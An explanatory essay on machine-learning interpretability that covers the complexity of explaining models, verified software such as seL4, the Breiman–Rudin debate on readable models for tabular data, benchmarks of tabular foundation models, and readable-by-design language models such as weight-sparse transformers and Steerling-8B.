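A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how much calculation it takes to answer the same question about each. One such question is how few facts about a case must change to reverse the model's decision.

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree that first asks whether an applicant has missed a payment.

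- If not, it asks whether she has a steady income, and accepts her if she does. If she doesn't, it asks whether she has savings, and accepts her only if the answer is yes.
- If she has missed a payment, it asks whether she has a guarantor, and refuses her if she doesn't. If she does, it asks whether she has a steady income, and accepts her only if the answer is yes.

An applicant has savings, but she has missed a payment and has neither a guarantor nor a steady income, so the bank refuses her. To find the fewest changes that would get her accepted, we can work backwards from the ends of the tree. Each acceptance counts as 0 and each refusal as ∞. The value of a question is the smaller of the values of its two branches, after adding 1 to the branch that doesn't match the applicant's real answer:

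- savings: min(0, ∞ + 1) = 0
- steady income, with no missed payment: min(0 + 1, 0) = 0
- steady income, with a missed payment and a guarantor: min(0 + 1, ∞) = 1
- guarantor: min(1 + 1, ∞) = 2
- missed payment: min(0 + 1, 2) = 1

One change is enough, since her savings would have got her the loan if she had not missed the payment. She can't change the past, so she may be more interested in the other route, finding both a guarantor and a steady income. The method visits each question once, so a tree with a million questions takes only about a million small steps.

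A linear model is easy too, because one can rank the facts by how much each contributes to the decision and change the most important ones first. No known method is always fast for neural networks. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 79 million ways to change up to five of them, and about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to change exactly twenty. Barceló and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for neural networks, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

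The ranking of models depends on the question. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means a fast method would overturn this widespread belief.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? | hard | fast | harder still |
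| Does a given set of facts guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| How many possible cases with given facts does the model accept? | fast | hard | hard |

Networks are never easier to analyse than trees or linear models, which supports the common view that networks are less interpretable. But one question is hard for trees, and a counting question is hard for linear models, although a fast method can approximate the count. Barceló and colleagues also found that the question about the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if an unproved assumption holds and the precision of the weights is limited.

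These results measure time against the size of the model, which favours decision trees. A tree needs over a million endpoints to tell whether an even number of twenty answers are "yes", while a network can do it with a few dozen neurons. A question about a tree may therefore take a long time to answer, even if that time is short relative to the tree's size. The results also describe the worst cases for each kind of model, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have captured what people mean by "interpretable".

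The same kind of theorem applies to the inner workings of networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one behaviour. One problem is to find the smallest group of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input when the rest are removed. This is hard, and probably harder if the group has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the group only has to be close to the smallest.

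Adolfi and colleagues propose a more modest goal that is easy to meet, which is to find a group of neurons that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining group may include many superfluous neurons, but it identifies one place where an intervention will have an effect. They suggest that popular methods for finding circuits work partly because they solve a problem similar to this one, which would also explain why their circuits sometimes fail on new inputs.

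Some of the hard problems can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which existing solvers often work well in practice. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. These theorems all concern analysing a finished network. Designers who plan for analysis from the start can avoid much of the search.

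### Software with a proof

Engineers have done this for some ordinary software. seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the central part that shares the processor and memory among other programs and keeps those programs apart. In 2009 its developers announced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always behave according to an exact specification. It follows, for instance, that the code never crashes. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly, though later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors.

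Rice's theorem did not prevent the proof, because the team needed to verify only one program and wrote it with the proof in mind. They avoided C features that make programs hard to reason about, such as calling a function through a stored address. The proof still ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including building tools, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. The team estimated that verifying another similar kernel would take about six person-years.

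CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, proved that the translated program behaves as the original code says it should. In 2009 he reported that the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, about three-quarters of them proof. Two years later, researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no errors in the parts Leroy had verified.

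Both programs are useful. In a DARPA project, seL4 helped to protect an unmanned Boeing helicopter against hackers, and a German company sells CompCert to makers of safety-critical software. The claim therefore can't be true of all software, since people can prove what these useful programs do. But verifying them took a lot of work for their size. At seL4's original rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying an operating system with ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, even if the work became no harder as the system grew.

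Their tasks are also narrow enough that the developers could write down exactly what a kernel or a compiler should do, and this matters more than their size. Nobody has a comparable specification of a good answer to an arbitrary question, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could write one even for recognising shapes by sight. Proposals for AI systems with safety proofs therefore usually aim to prove a more limited claim than that the system is always right.

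## Readable and unreadable models for predictions from tables of data

Nobody can specify exactly which borrowers will repay a loan, which patients will die of an illness or which prisoners will offend again. Banks, hospitals and courts that want such predictions use models that learn from past cases. The data usually come in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each fact, such as age or income. Much of the dispute over the claim of practice is about tables like these, because both readable and opaque models can predict well from them.

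### Three ways to score an applicant

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. She has missed one payment, owes £12,000 and earns £30,000 a year. A decision tree might check whether she has missed a payment, and then whether she owes more than £10,000. If 40 per cent of past borrowers who had missed a payment and owed more than £10,000 defaulted, the tree estimates her risk at 40 per cent.

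A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees. The training procedure gives everyone the same starting score, fits a small tree to the errors that remain, adds the tree's output to the score, and repeats. To turn a score s into a risk between 0 and 1, the model uses

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If a tenth of all borrowers default, every applicant starts with a score of −2.2. Three trees might add 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for this applicant, which gives her a score of −0.7 and a risk of 33 per cent. A person could check three trees, but a real model may have hundreds or thousands, and most of them combine several facts, so the effect of her debt depends on the rest of her record in more ways than a person can follow.

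A generalized additive model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the values:

s = b + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt) + f₃(income)

If b is −2.2 and the curves give 0.9 for one missed payment, 0.5 for her debt and 0.3 for her income, her score is −0.5 and her risk is 38 per cent. The bank can draw all three curves on one page. A modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), also consists of many small trees, but each tree uses only one fact or one of a few chosen pairs. All the trees that use only debt add up to a single curve, however many there are. Ordinary boosted trees are therefore hard to read mainly because they mix facts. But the restriction makes additive models predict less well when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many facts, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out.

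### Breiman against Rudin

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) argued that the most accurate predictors tend to be complex, and that people should not give up accuracy to get a model they can interpret. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the data. For interpretability he gave trees an A+ and forests an F, and for prediction he gave trees a B and forests an A+. The forests made fewer errors on every data set he listed, but the margin varied widely. They cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent for recognising letters of the alphabet, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent for predicting diabetes.

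Breiman also thought that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to the process that produced the data, so a clear explanation taken from it may be wrong. He recommended first finding an accurate model and then extracting information from it, for example by shuffling the values in one column and measuring how much the errors increase.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejected both parts of this advice. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argued that a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network if the table's columns are meaningful and analysts prepare the data well. She also criticised a DARPA chart of the supposed trade-off, similar to the one Gunning showed, because it wasn't based on data and its axes had no units.

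One of her examples is a model with three rules, which predicts that a released prisoner will be arrested within two years if

- he is a man aged 18 to 20,
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- the person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 facts about each person. COMPAS is also more prone to data-entry errors because it needs so many answers. If clerks enter one answer in a hundred incorrectly, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake.

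This example is stronger evidence against COMPAS than against the trade-off. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably understand it if its owner didn't keep it secret. The comparison therefore does not show that simple rules can match a complicated trained model. A 2018 competition run by FICO is more relevant. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it, but Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

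A computer also chose the points in another of her examples, although the result looks simple enough that a probation officer could have written it. A prisoner gets one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The estimated risk of arrest within three years is 11.9 per cent for a score of −1, 26.9 for 0, 50.0 for 1, 73.1 for 2, 88.1 for 3 and 95.3 for 4. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, so his estimated risk is 73.1 per cent.

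To find such models, a program looks for the lowest value of

error on past cases + λ × number of rules or terms

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in the worst case, but the program that produced the three rules took less than a minute on the Florida data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning do not try to build a readable model, so where no good one exists, the reason may only be that people have not tried hard enough to find it.

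Rudin also objects to Breiman's plan of explaining an accurate model afterwards. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and even when it agrees, it may reach the prediction in a different way from the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that never uses race could have produced the same pattern.

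She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. This is a reason to doubt any comparison that uses a fixed data set, including most of those below.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

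A readable model can also reveal a danger that accuracy tests miss. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, revisited it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. But a rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

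The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they did not know what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

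Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk predicted the test patients' outcomes more accurately. The less accurate model was more useful because the hospital wanted to decide on treatment, and the data described the outcomes of patients who had already been treated.

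A doctor who already suspected the problem could have found it in the neural network too, by changing the entry for asthma and watching the prediction. The readable model had the advantage of showing doctors a pattern they had not thought to ask about, although they still needed medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous. When Caruana and his colleagues later fitted an additive model with terms for some pairs of facts to the pneumonia data, it learned the asthma pattern as well, and a doctor could delete the asthma term. The model scored about 0.86 on the same measure, slightly better than a random forest, so readability did not reduce accuracy in this case.

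### Why an accurate simple model might exist

There is also a theoretical argument that such ties should be common. Breiman used the name "Rashomon", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, for the fact that very different models can fit the same data equally well. For a family of models F and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε

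If the lowest error is 20 per cent and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 21 per cent. Rudin argues that this set is often very large when data are limited, and that a large and varied set probably contains a model simple enough to read.

A large Rashomon set may still contain no simple model, because simple models resemble one another and may all fail together if the outcome depends on a complicated interaction. If they were scattered at random, and one model in a hundred belonged to the Rashomon set, the chance that none of 1,000 simple models belonged to it would be only about 1 in 23,000. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr (2022) dealt with this in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* by adding a condition. Roughly, the simple models must be spread closely enough through the larger family that any big enough region of it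 contains one. It is hard to check directly whether a given data set meets this condition, but they suggest that similar performance from several different learning methods is a practical sign that it does.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set might be large for loans, medicine and crime in particular. Outcomes in these areas are noisy, since two people with identical records may behave differently. Noise makes complex models more likely to fit accidents in the training data, so they do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test their models and switch to a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models tends to be nearly as good as the best one.

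The last step does not guarantee that the best simple model matches the best complex one, because each family's Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model in that family. The argument also assumes that analysts respond to noise by simplifying, but they can instead average many complex models, as a random forest does, so that the effects of noise partly cancel out.

Limited data can also make models look equally accurate when they are not. At an accuracy of about 80 per cent, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 test cases, but by only 0.04 points with a million. Two models that seem equally good in a small study may therefore differ by a percentage point, which matters to a bank with millions of customers.

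### When readability must cost accuracy

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy (2020) avoided defining interpretability in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They supposed that somebody has already decided which models count as interpretable, and asked what happens to accuracy if the training procedure may choose only from those. Two things determine the result:

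error of the chosen model = lowest error in the family + extra error from choosing with limited data

Restricting the choice to readable models can never lower the error of the best available model, but it often lowers the extra error that comes from having limited data. Suppose the best of all models has an error of 10 per cent and the best readable model has an error of 12 per cent. With a small data set, the extra error might be 4 points when choosing from all models and 1 point when choosing from readable ones, so the readable model would be more accurate, with a total error of 13 per cent rather than 14. With enough data, both extra errors nearly vanish and the readable model is about 2 points worse. Requiring readability must therefore reduce accuracy if the best possible model is not readable and there is enough data to find a model close to it.

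The accuracy lost by requiring a readable model also depends on which models count as readable. If two drugs each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out, patients who take exactly one recover, and those who take both or neither stay ill. When the four groups are equally large, an additive model without terms for pairs of variables can classify at most three of them correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent. A decision tree with two levels of questions classifies all four correctly, so requiring a readable model reduces accuracy here only if small trees do not count as readable.

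### What the comparisons found

Older comparisons found modest gaps between simple and complex models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of data sets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which combinations of many models were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off and found that readable types of model were not inherently easier to explain.

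*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, one of the largest recent studies, compares readable models only with each other. It tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets, in more than 700,000 training runs. It measured readability by the number of non-zero weights in a linear model and the number of nodes in a tree, because its researchers knew of no common scale for different types of model. EBMs did best overall. Both EBMs and short formulas found by computer search clearly beat linear models at predicting numbers, such as prices. Most methods performed about equally well at predicting one of two categories, such as default or repayment.

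In the same study, a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about a hundred times as much computing time as the standard one. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. The study did not include opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. It cites work by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

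*XNNTab* (2025) does include opaque models, although it tests them on only seven data sets. It also presents XNNTab, a new method that trains a neural network to use features people can describe. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, averaged over the categories. A perfect model scores 1.

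| Data set | Best opaque model | Better of logistic regression and a single tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

The gap between the first two columns of scores ranges from 0.015 to 0.190, and this variation matters more than the average. Choosing a traditional readable model lowers the score only slightly on some tables but severely on others. XNNTab closes most of the largest gap, but its inventors ran the test, and its descriptions of a network's features are a weaker form of explanation than a tree that someone can follow by hand.

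### Tabular foundation models

Opaque models have since improved a great deal. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a huge number of tables, which other people can then apply to their own tables without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, describes one with about 53 million parameters for predicting categories. Prior Labs trained it entirely on artificial tables. A user gives it past cases with known outcomes, along with a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome.

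To make a prediction, the network turns each row into a list of numbers and compares the new row with the old ones. The last step is a weighted average

p = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

where yᵢ is 1 if past case i had the outcome in question and 0 if not, and the weights α add up to 1. (The network averages several such sums.) If past borrowers who defaulted receive 0.3 of the total weight, the predicted risk is 30 per cent. A bank could list the borrowers who counted most, which looks like a readable explanation. But millions of parameters determine why those borrowers counted, so only the final step is easy to follow.

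Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 data sets by hand for *TabArena* and kept 51 as suitable for comparing methods. The four strongest methods across all 51 were two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. They also tested the EBM, which was not among these four. An early foundation model, TabPFNv2, was far ahead on the smaller tables it could handle. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the full ranking as of October 2026 in *TabAbax*. Foundation models held the top 19 of 99 places, and the best boosted trees ranked 25th.

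Rankings don't show how much better one method is than another. Cheng and colleagues also give average gaps for BeyondArena, a larger benchmark that *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced. It has 142 data sets, which range from 155 to about 1.3 million rows according to *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026). A method's gap on a data set is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than its own, and these gaps are averaged over the data sets.

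| Method | All data sets | Predicting numbers | Predicting categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 7.8% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 11.0% | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 15.5% | 6.2% | 19.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.4% | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| Random forest | 23.5% | 14.4% | 27.6% |
| Linear model | 29.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |

The last four rows show versions that combine several tuned models. The linear model is only slightly behind the random forest, Breiman's example of an excellent predictor, at predicting categories, but it is far behind at predicting numbers. This fits the finding in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that the choice of method matters more for numbers. The foundation models are well ahead of both the linear model and the random forest.

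These results have reopened the dispute, and they count against Rudin's view as a general rule. If the argument from noise is right, ties should be most common when data are scarce, but foundation models first took the lead on small tables. They seem to have found patterns that earlier opaque models missed, so readable and opaque models may have tied in the past partly because neither was very good. However, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), combinations of ordinary neural networks still do best on very large tables and when a model must predict for later dates or for groups it has not seen, such as patients at a new hospital.

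The benchmark probably exaggerates how much less accurate readable models are, though. The linear model is the only readable method of the 41 in the BeyondArena ranking, which includes no EBMs, rule lists or small trees. The gaps are relative, so if a linear model has an error of 2 per cent and the best method has 1.4 per cent, the gap is 30 per cent. A bank might not care about that difference. Erickson and colleagues also note that their benchmark leaves out the work of constructing better columns, which Rudin considers the main benefit of a readable model.

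Foundation models might also help people improve readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which combinations of facts an additive model should include. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) aims to make predictions of this kind with simple linear models.

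### Why images and language are different

Even if readable and unreadable models predicted equally well on loan data, that would be little evidence of how they compare on photographs or text. People do much of the work of understanding a loan table before a model is trained on it, when they decide to record income and missed payments. A photograph is made of millions of pixels, and no single pixel means anything. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, although the picture still shows the same dog. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would therefore be inaccurate, and useless as an explanation. Words have meanings, but these depend on order and context, so a model that adds up a separate score for each word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same total.

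The argument from noise is also weaker here. People nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, so a model that recognises dogs has much more room to improve than one that predicts who will develop diabetes. Breiman's results showed the same contrast between recognising letters and predicting diabetes. The next word in a text is often uncertain, but language models learn from so much text that even small differences between them can be measured. Far fewer models will therefore be practically tied with the best.

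Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images, but thinks networks can still be partly readable without losing accuracy. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can see which parts the network compared and how much each one counted, but they can't easily see why it rated two throats as similar, because that rating comes from the many layers underneath.

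## Language models built to be readable

In Rudin's bird-identifying network, people can follow the last step but not the many layers before it. Researchers can design a language model the same way, or they can try to make the whole network simple enough to trace. They have tried both approaches and measured the effect on capability.

### Removing most of the connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network reads these lists and adds to them. Some layers process each token separately. Others use attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on what those tokens contain. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the learned weights are nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to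 nearly every entry in the list.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The network started dense, and they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

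These were small models, trained on Python code that other language models had written. To measure how readable the small models were, the researchers created 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a program then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. As in Rudin's search for short rule lists, the program minimised the error plus a penalty for size, measured here by the number of neurons and other small components kept. It froze each discarded component at its average value so that the rest of the network still received typical inputs. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

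The part that remains is a circuit, and the researchers measured its size by counting its connections. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead removed a circuit and kept everything else, the model did much worse at the task, which is good evidence that it depends on the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also plotted circuit size against loss to estimate the trade-off frontier. When they kept a network the same size and set more of its weights to zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. When they made the network larger and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, circuit size and loss both fell. A larger network has more possible arrangements of the same number of connections. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three places out of ten, but 161,700 ways to choose three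 out of a hundred.

In these experiments, a developer could make a model more readable without losing capability only by using a bigger network. When the network's size was fixed, more readable models were less capable. Training for longer did not remove this trade-off, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

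### A circuit that counts brackets

A circuit's size is only a rough guide to whether people can understand it, so the researchers also worked out by hand how three circuits work. The circuit for quotation marks is the simplest, with 12 nodes (neurons or other single components) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. When the quotation is ready to close, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type.

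Another circuit closes lists of numbers. In Python, the list [4, 7, 1 needs one closing bracket, but the nested list [[4, 7, 1 needs two. The circuit has three steps:

- A detector gives every opening bracket a high value.
- Attention averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and the network uses this average as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
- Attention in a later layer compares the average with a threshold, and makes two closing brackets more likely if the average is above it.

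As an example with invented numbers, suppose the detector's value is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list averages 1/20 = 0.05 and gets one closing bracket, while a nested list averages 2/20 = 0.10 and gets two.

This method has a weakness because the average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. If a programmer's comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average rises to 0.10, and the model should wrongly use two. The researchers tested both cases, and the model made both mistakes. Long lists fooled the whole network, not just the circuit they had extracted, and also fooled dense models of similar capability.

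Here people used a mechanical explanation to predict how a model would fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is one of the main reasons designers want to understand a system. A plausible explanation that did not describe the real computation would probably not have predicted these failures. But the model was readable partly because it used a crude method. A more capable model would have to count brackets properly in long programs, and its circuit might be more complicated.

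Explaining each of the three circuits took about a day, and the researchers had chosen them because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about four years to explain a thousand behaviours. For the bracket circuit, the researchers left out 59 components with 1,217 connections. Some of these seemed to repeat or strengthen what the circuit already did, and the researchers adjusted other values to make up for leaving them out.

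The circuits also did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness. It takes a part of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, replaces its value with its value on some other text, and checks that the result doesn't change. This is harder to pass than a test that freezes the part at its average. In the more complex circuits, some neurons were still used in several unrelated tasks.

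### Why sparse models are expensive

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Much of the extra computing time comes from how modern chips work. They are fastest when multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and they are no faster if most of those numbers are zero. On an H100, a widely used AI chip, the units specialised for this work can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower units, so it saves time only if nearly all the weights are zero. The researchers found skipping them worthwhile when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were non-zero.

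Training also wastes computation, because the program has to calculate how every weight should change, including those that are currently zero, to decide which to keep. Gao and colleagues suggest several better programs that could reduce this waste. But they think sparse models can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones, even on specially designed chips, because connecting arbitrary pairs of numbers takes extra chip space.

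They therefore consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and to look for the same circuits in more capable dense models. They also suggest studying only a few important behaviours, such as deception.

In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one, and trained "bridges" to translate between the two models' internal values. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change for a different task worked less well. If this method can be extended, designers may be able to learn from a sparse model without using it for the work itself.

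The researchers also mention the more pessimistic possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, the claim of principle would be much more plausible, but their experiments involved only simple tasks and cannot test this possibility.

### Sending predictions through named concepts

Changing only the step just before a network's output takes much less compute than changing the whole network. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs took this approach to build Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They tried to make it express each prediction in terms of concepts that people recognise. A concept could be a subject, such as Mediterranean cuisine, or a style, such as sarcasm.

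The team first chose the concepts, using software that collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and ran it on over a trillion tokens of training data.

Before an ordinary language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, which we can call h. Steerling-8B has an extra layer, the concept module, which divides h into three parts:

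h = k + u + e

Here k comes from the named concepts, u comes from about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without names, and e is the remainder. Each named concept has its own direction, which is a list of numbers, and k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

The model calculates a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the entries in h, and a higher score makes the token more likely. The score therefore splits into the same parts as h. For the token "goal", the concept of football might add 2.1, past events might add 0.3, and cookery might subtract 0.4, so the named concepts contribute 2.0. If the unnamed concepts add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the total score is 4.0. A person can see that football contributed most among the named concepts, and can raise or lower its strength to change what the model writes.

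The training labels apply to passages and not to single words, so the module learns from the chance that a concept occurs at least once in a passage. If its estimates for three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this chance is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64

Training raises this number if the passage has the label and lowers it otherwise. It also discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, and randomly blanks out some of the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

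Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in being a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. It produces text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. One reason for this choice was that a diffusion model is trained on text with missing words, so people can sensibly ask how its output would change without a given word.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

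To find out how much capability the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They used four budgets of computing power for each family and several sizes of model at each budget. They then fitted a curve to the best results,

loss = a × C^b

where C is the computing power, and a and b are constants. A more negative b means that the loss falls faster as computing power grows. They also used a more detailed formula to estimate the limit that the loss would approach with unlimited data and parameters.

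| Family | b | Fall in loss from ten times the computing power | Estimated limit (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The team concluded that the module causes a small, fixed shift rather than a growing penalty. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same however large the model is, so doubling a network's width doubles the size of the module but roughly quadruples the rest. The module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and the team expects it to make up less than 1 per cent of the largest models.

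The results support the view that the penalty did not grow over the range the team tested. But the "fixed" shift is a change in b, and two curves with different values of b do not stay a constant distance apart. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the concept module would eventually overtake those without it. The team does not claim this, and thinks the curves for the concept models are too steep because the module is such a burden on the smallest models. If so, we can't use the curves to determine exactly how much the module worsens a large model's performance, and the wide intervals for the limits are consistent with quite different answers.

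They also tested whether the small models could predict Steerling-8B's loss. The actual loss was 2.72, while the detailed formula predicted 2.61 and the simpler curve about 2.25. The detailed formula's prediction was reasonably good, but it shows only that concept models improve predictably. Measuring how much the module raises the loss at this size would require training the same model on the same data without it.

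The team found that readability improved with scale as well. Larger training runs generally produced models that identified concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder, and separated named from unnamed concepts better. The directions of the named concepts also pointed to more suitable words, as rated by another language model, which gave Steerling-8B 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. This result is encouraging for anyone who fears that capable models must be harder to read, but the training rewarded things closely related to three of the four measures, and all four concern only the concept module.

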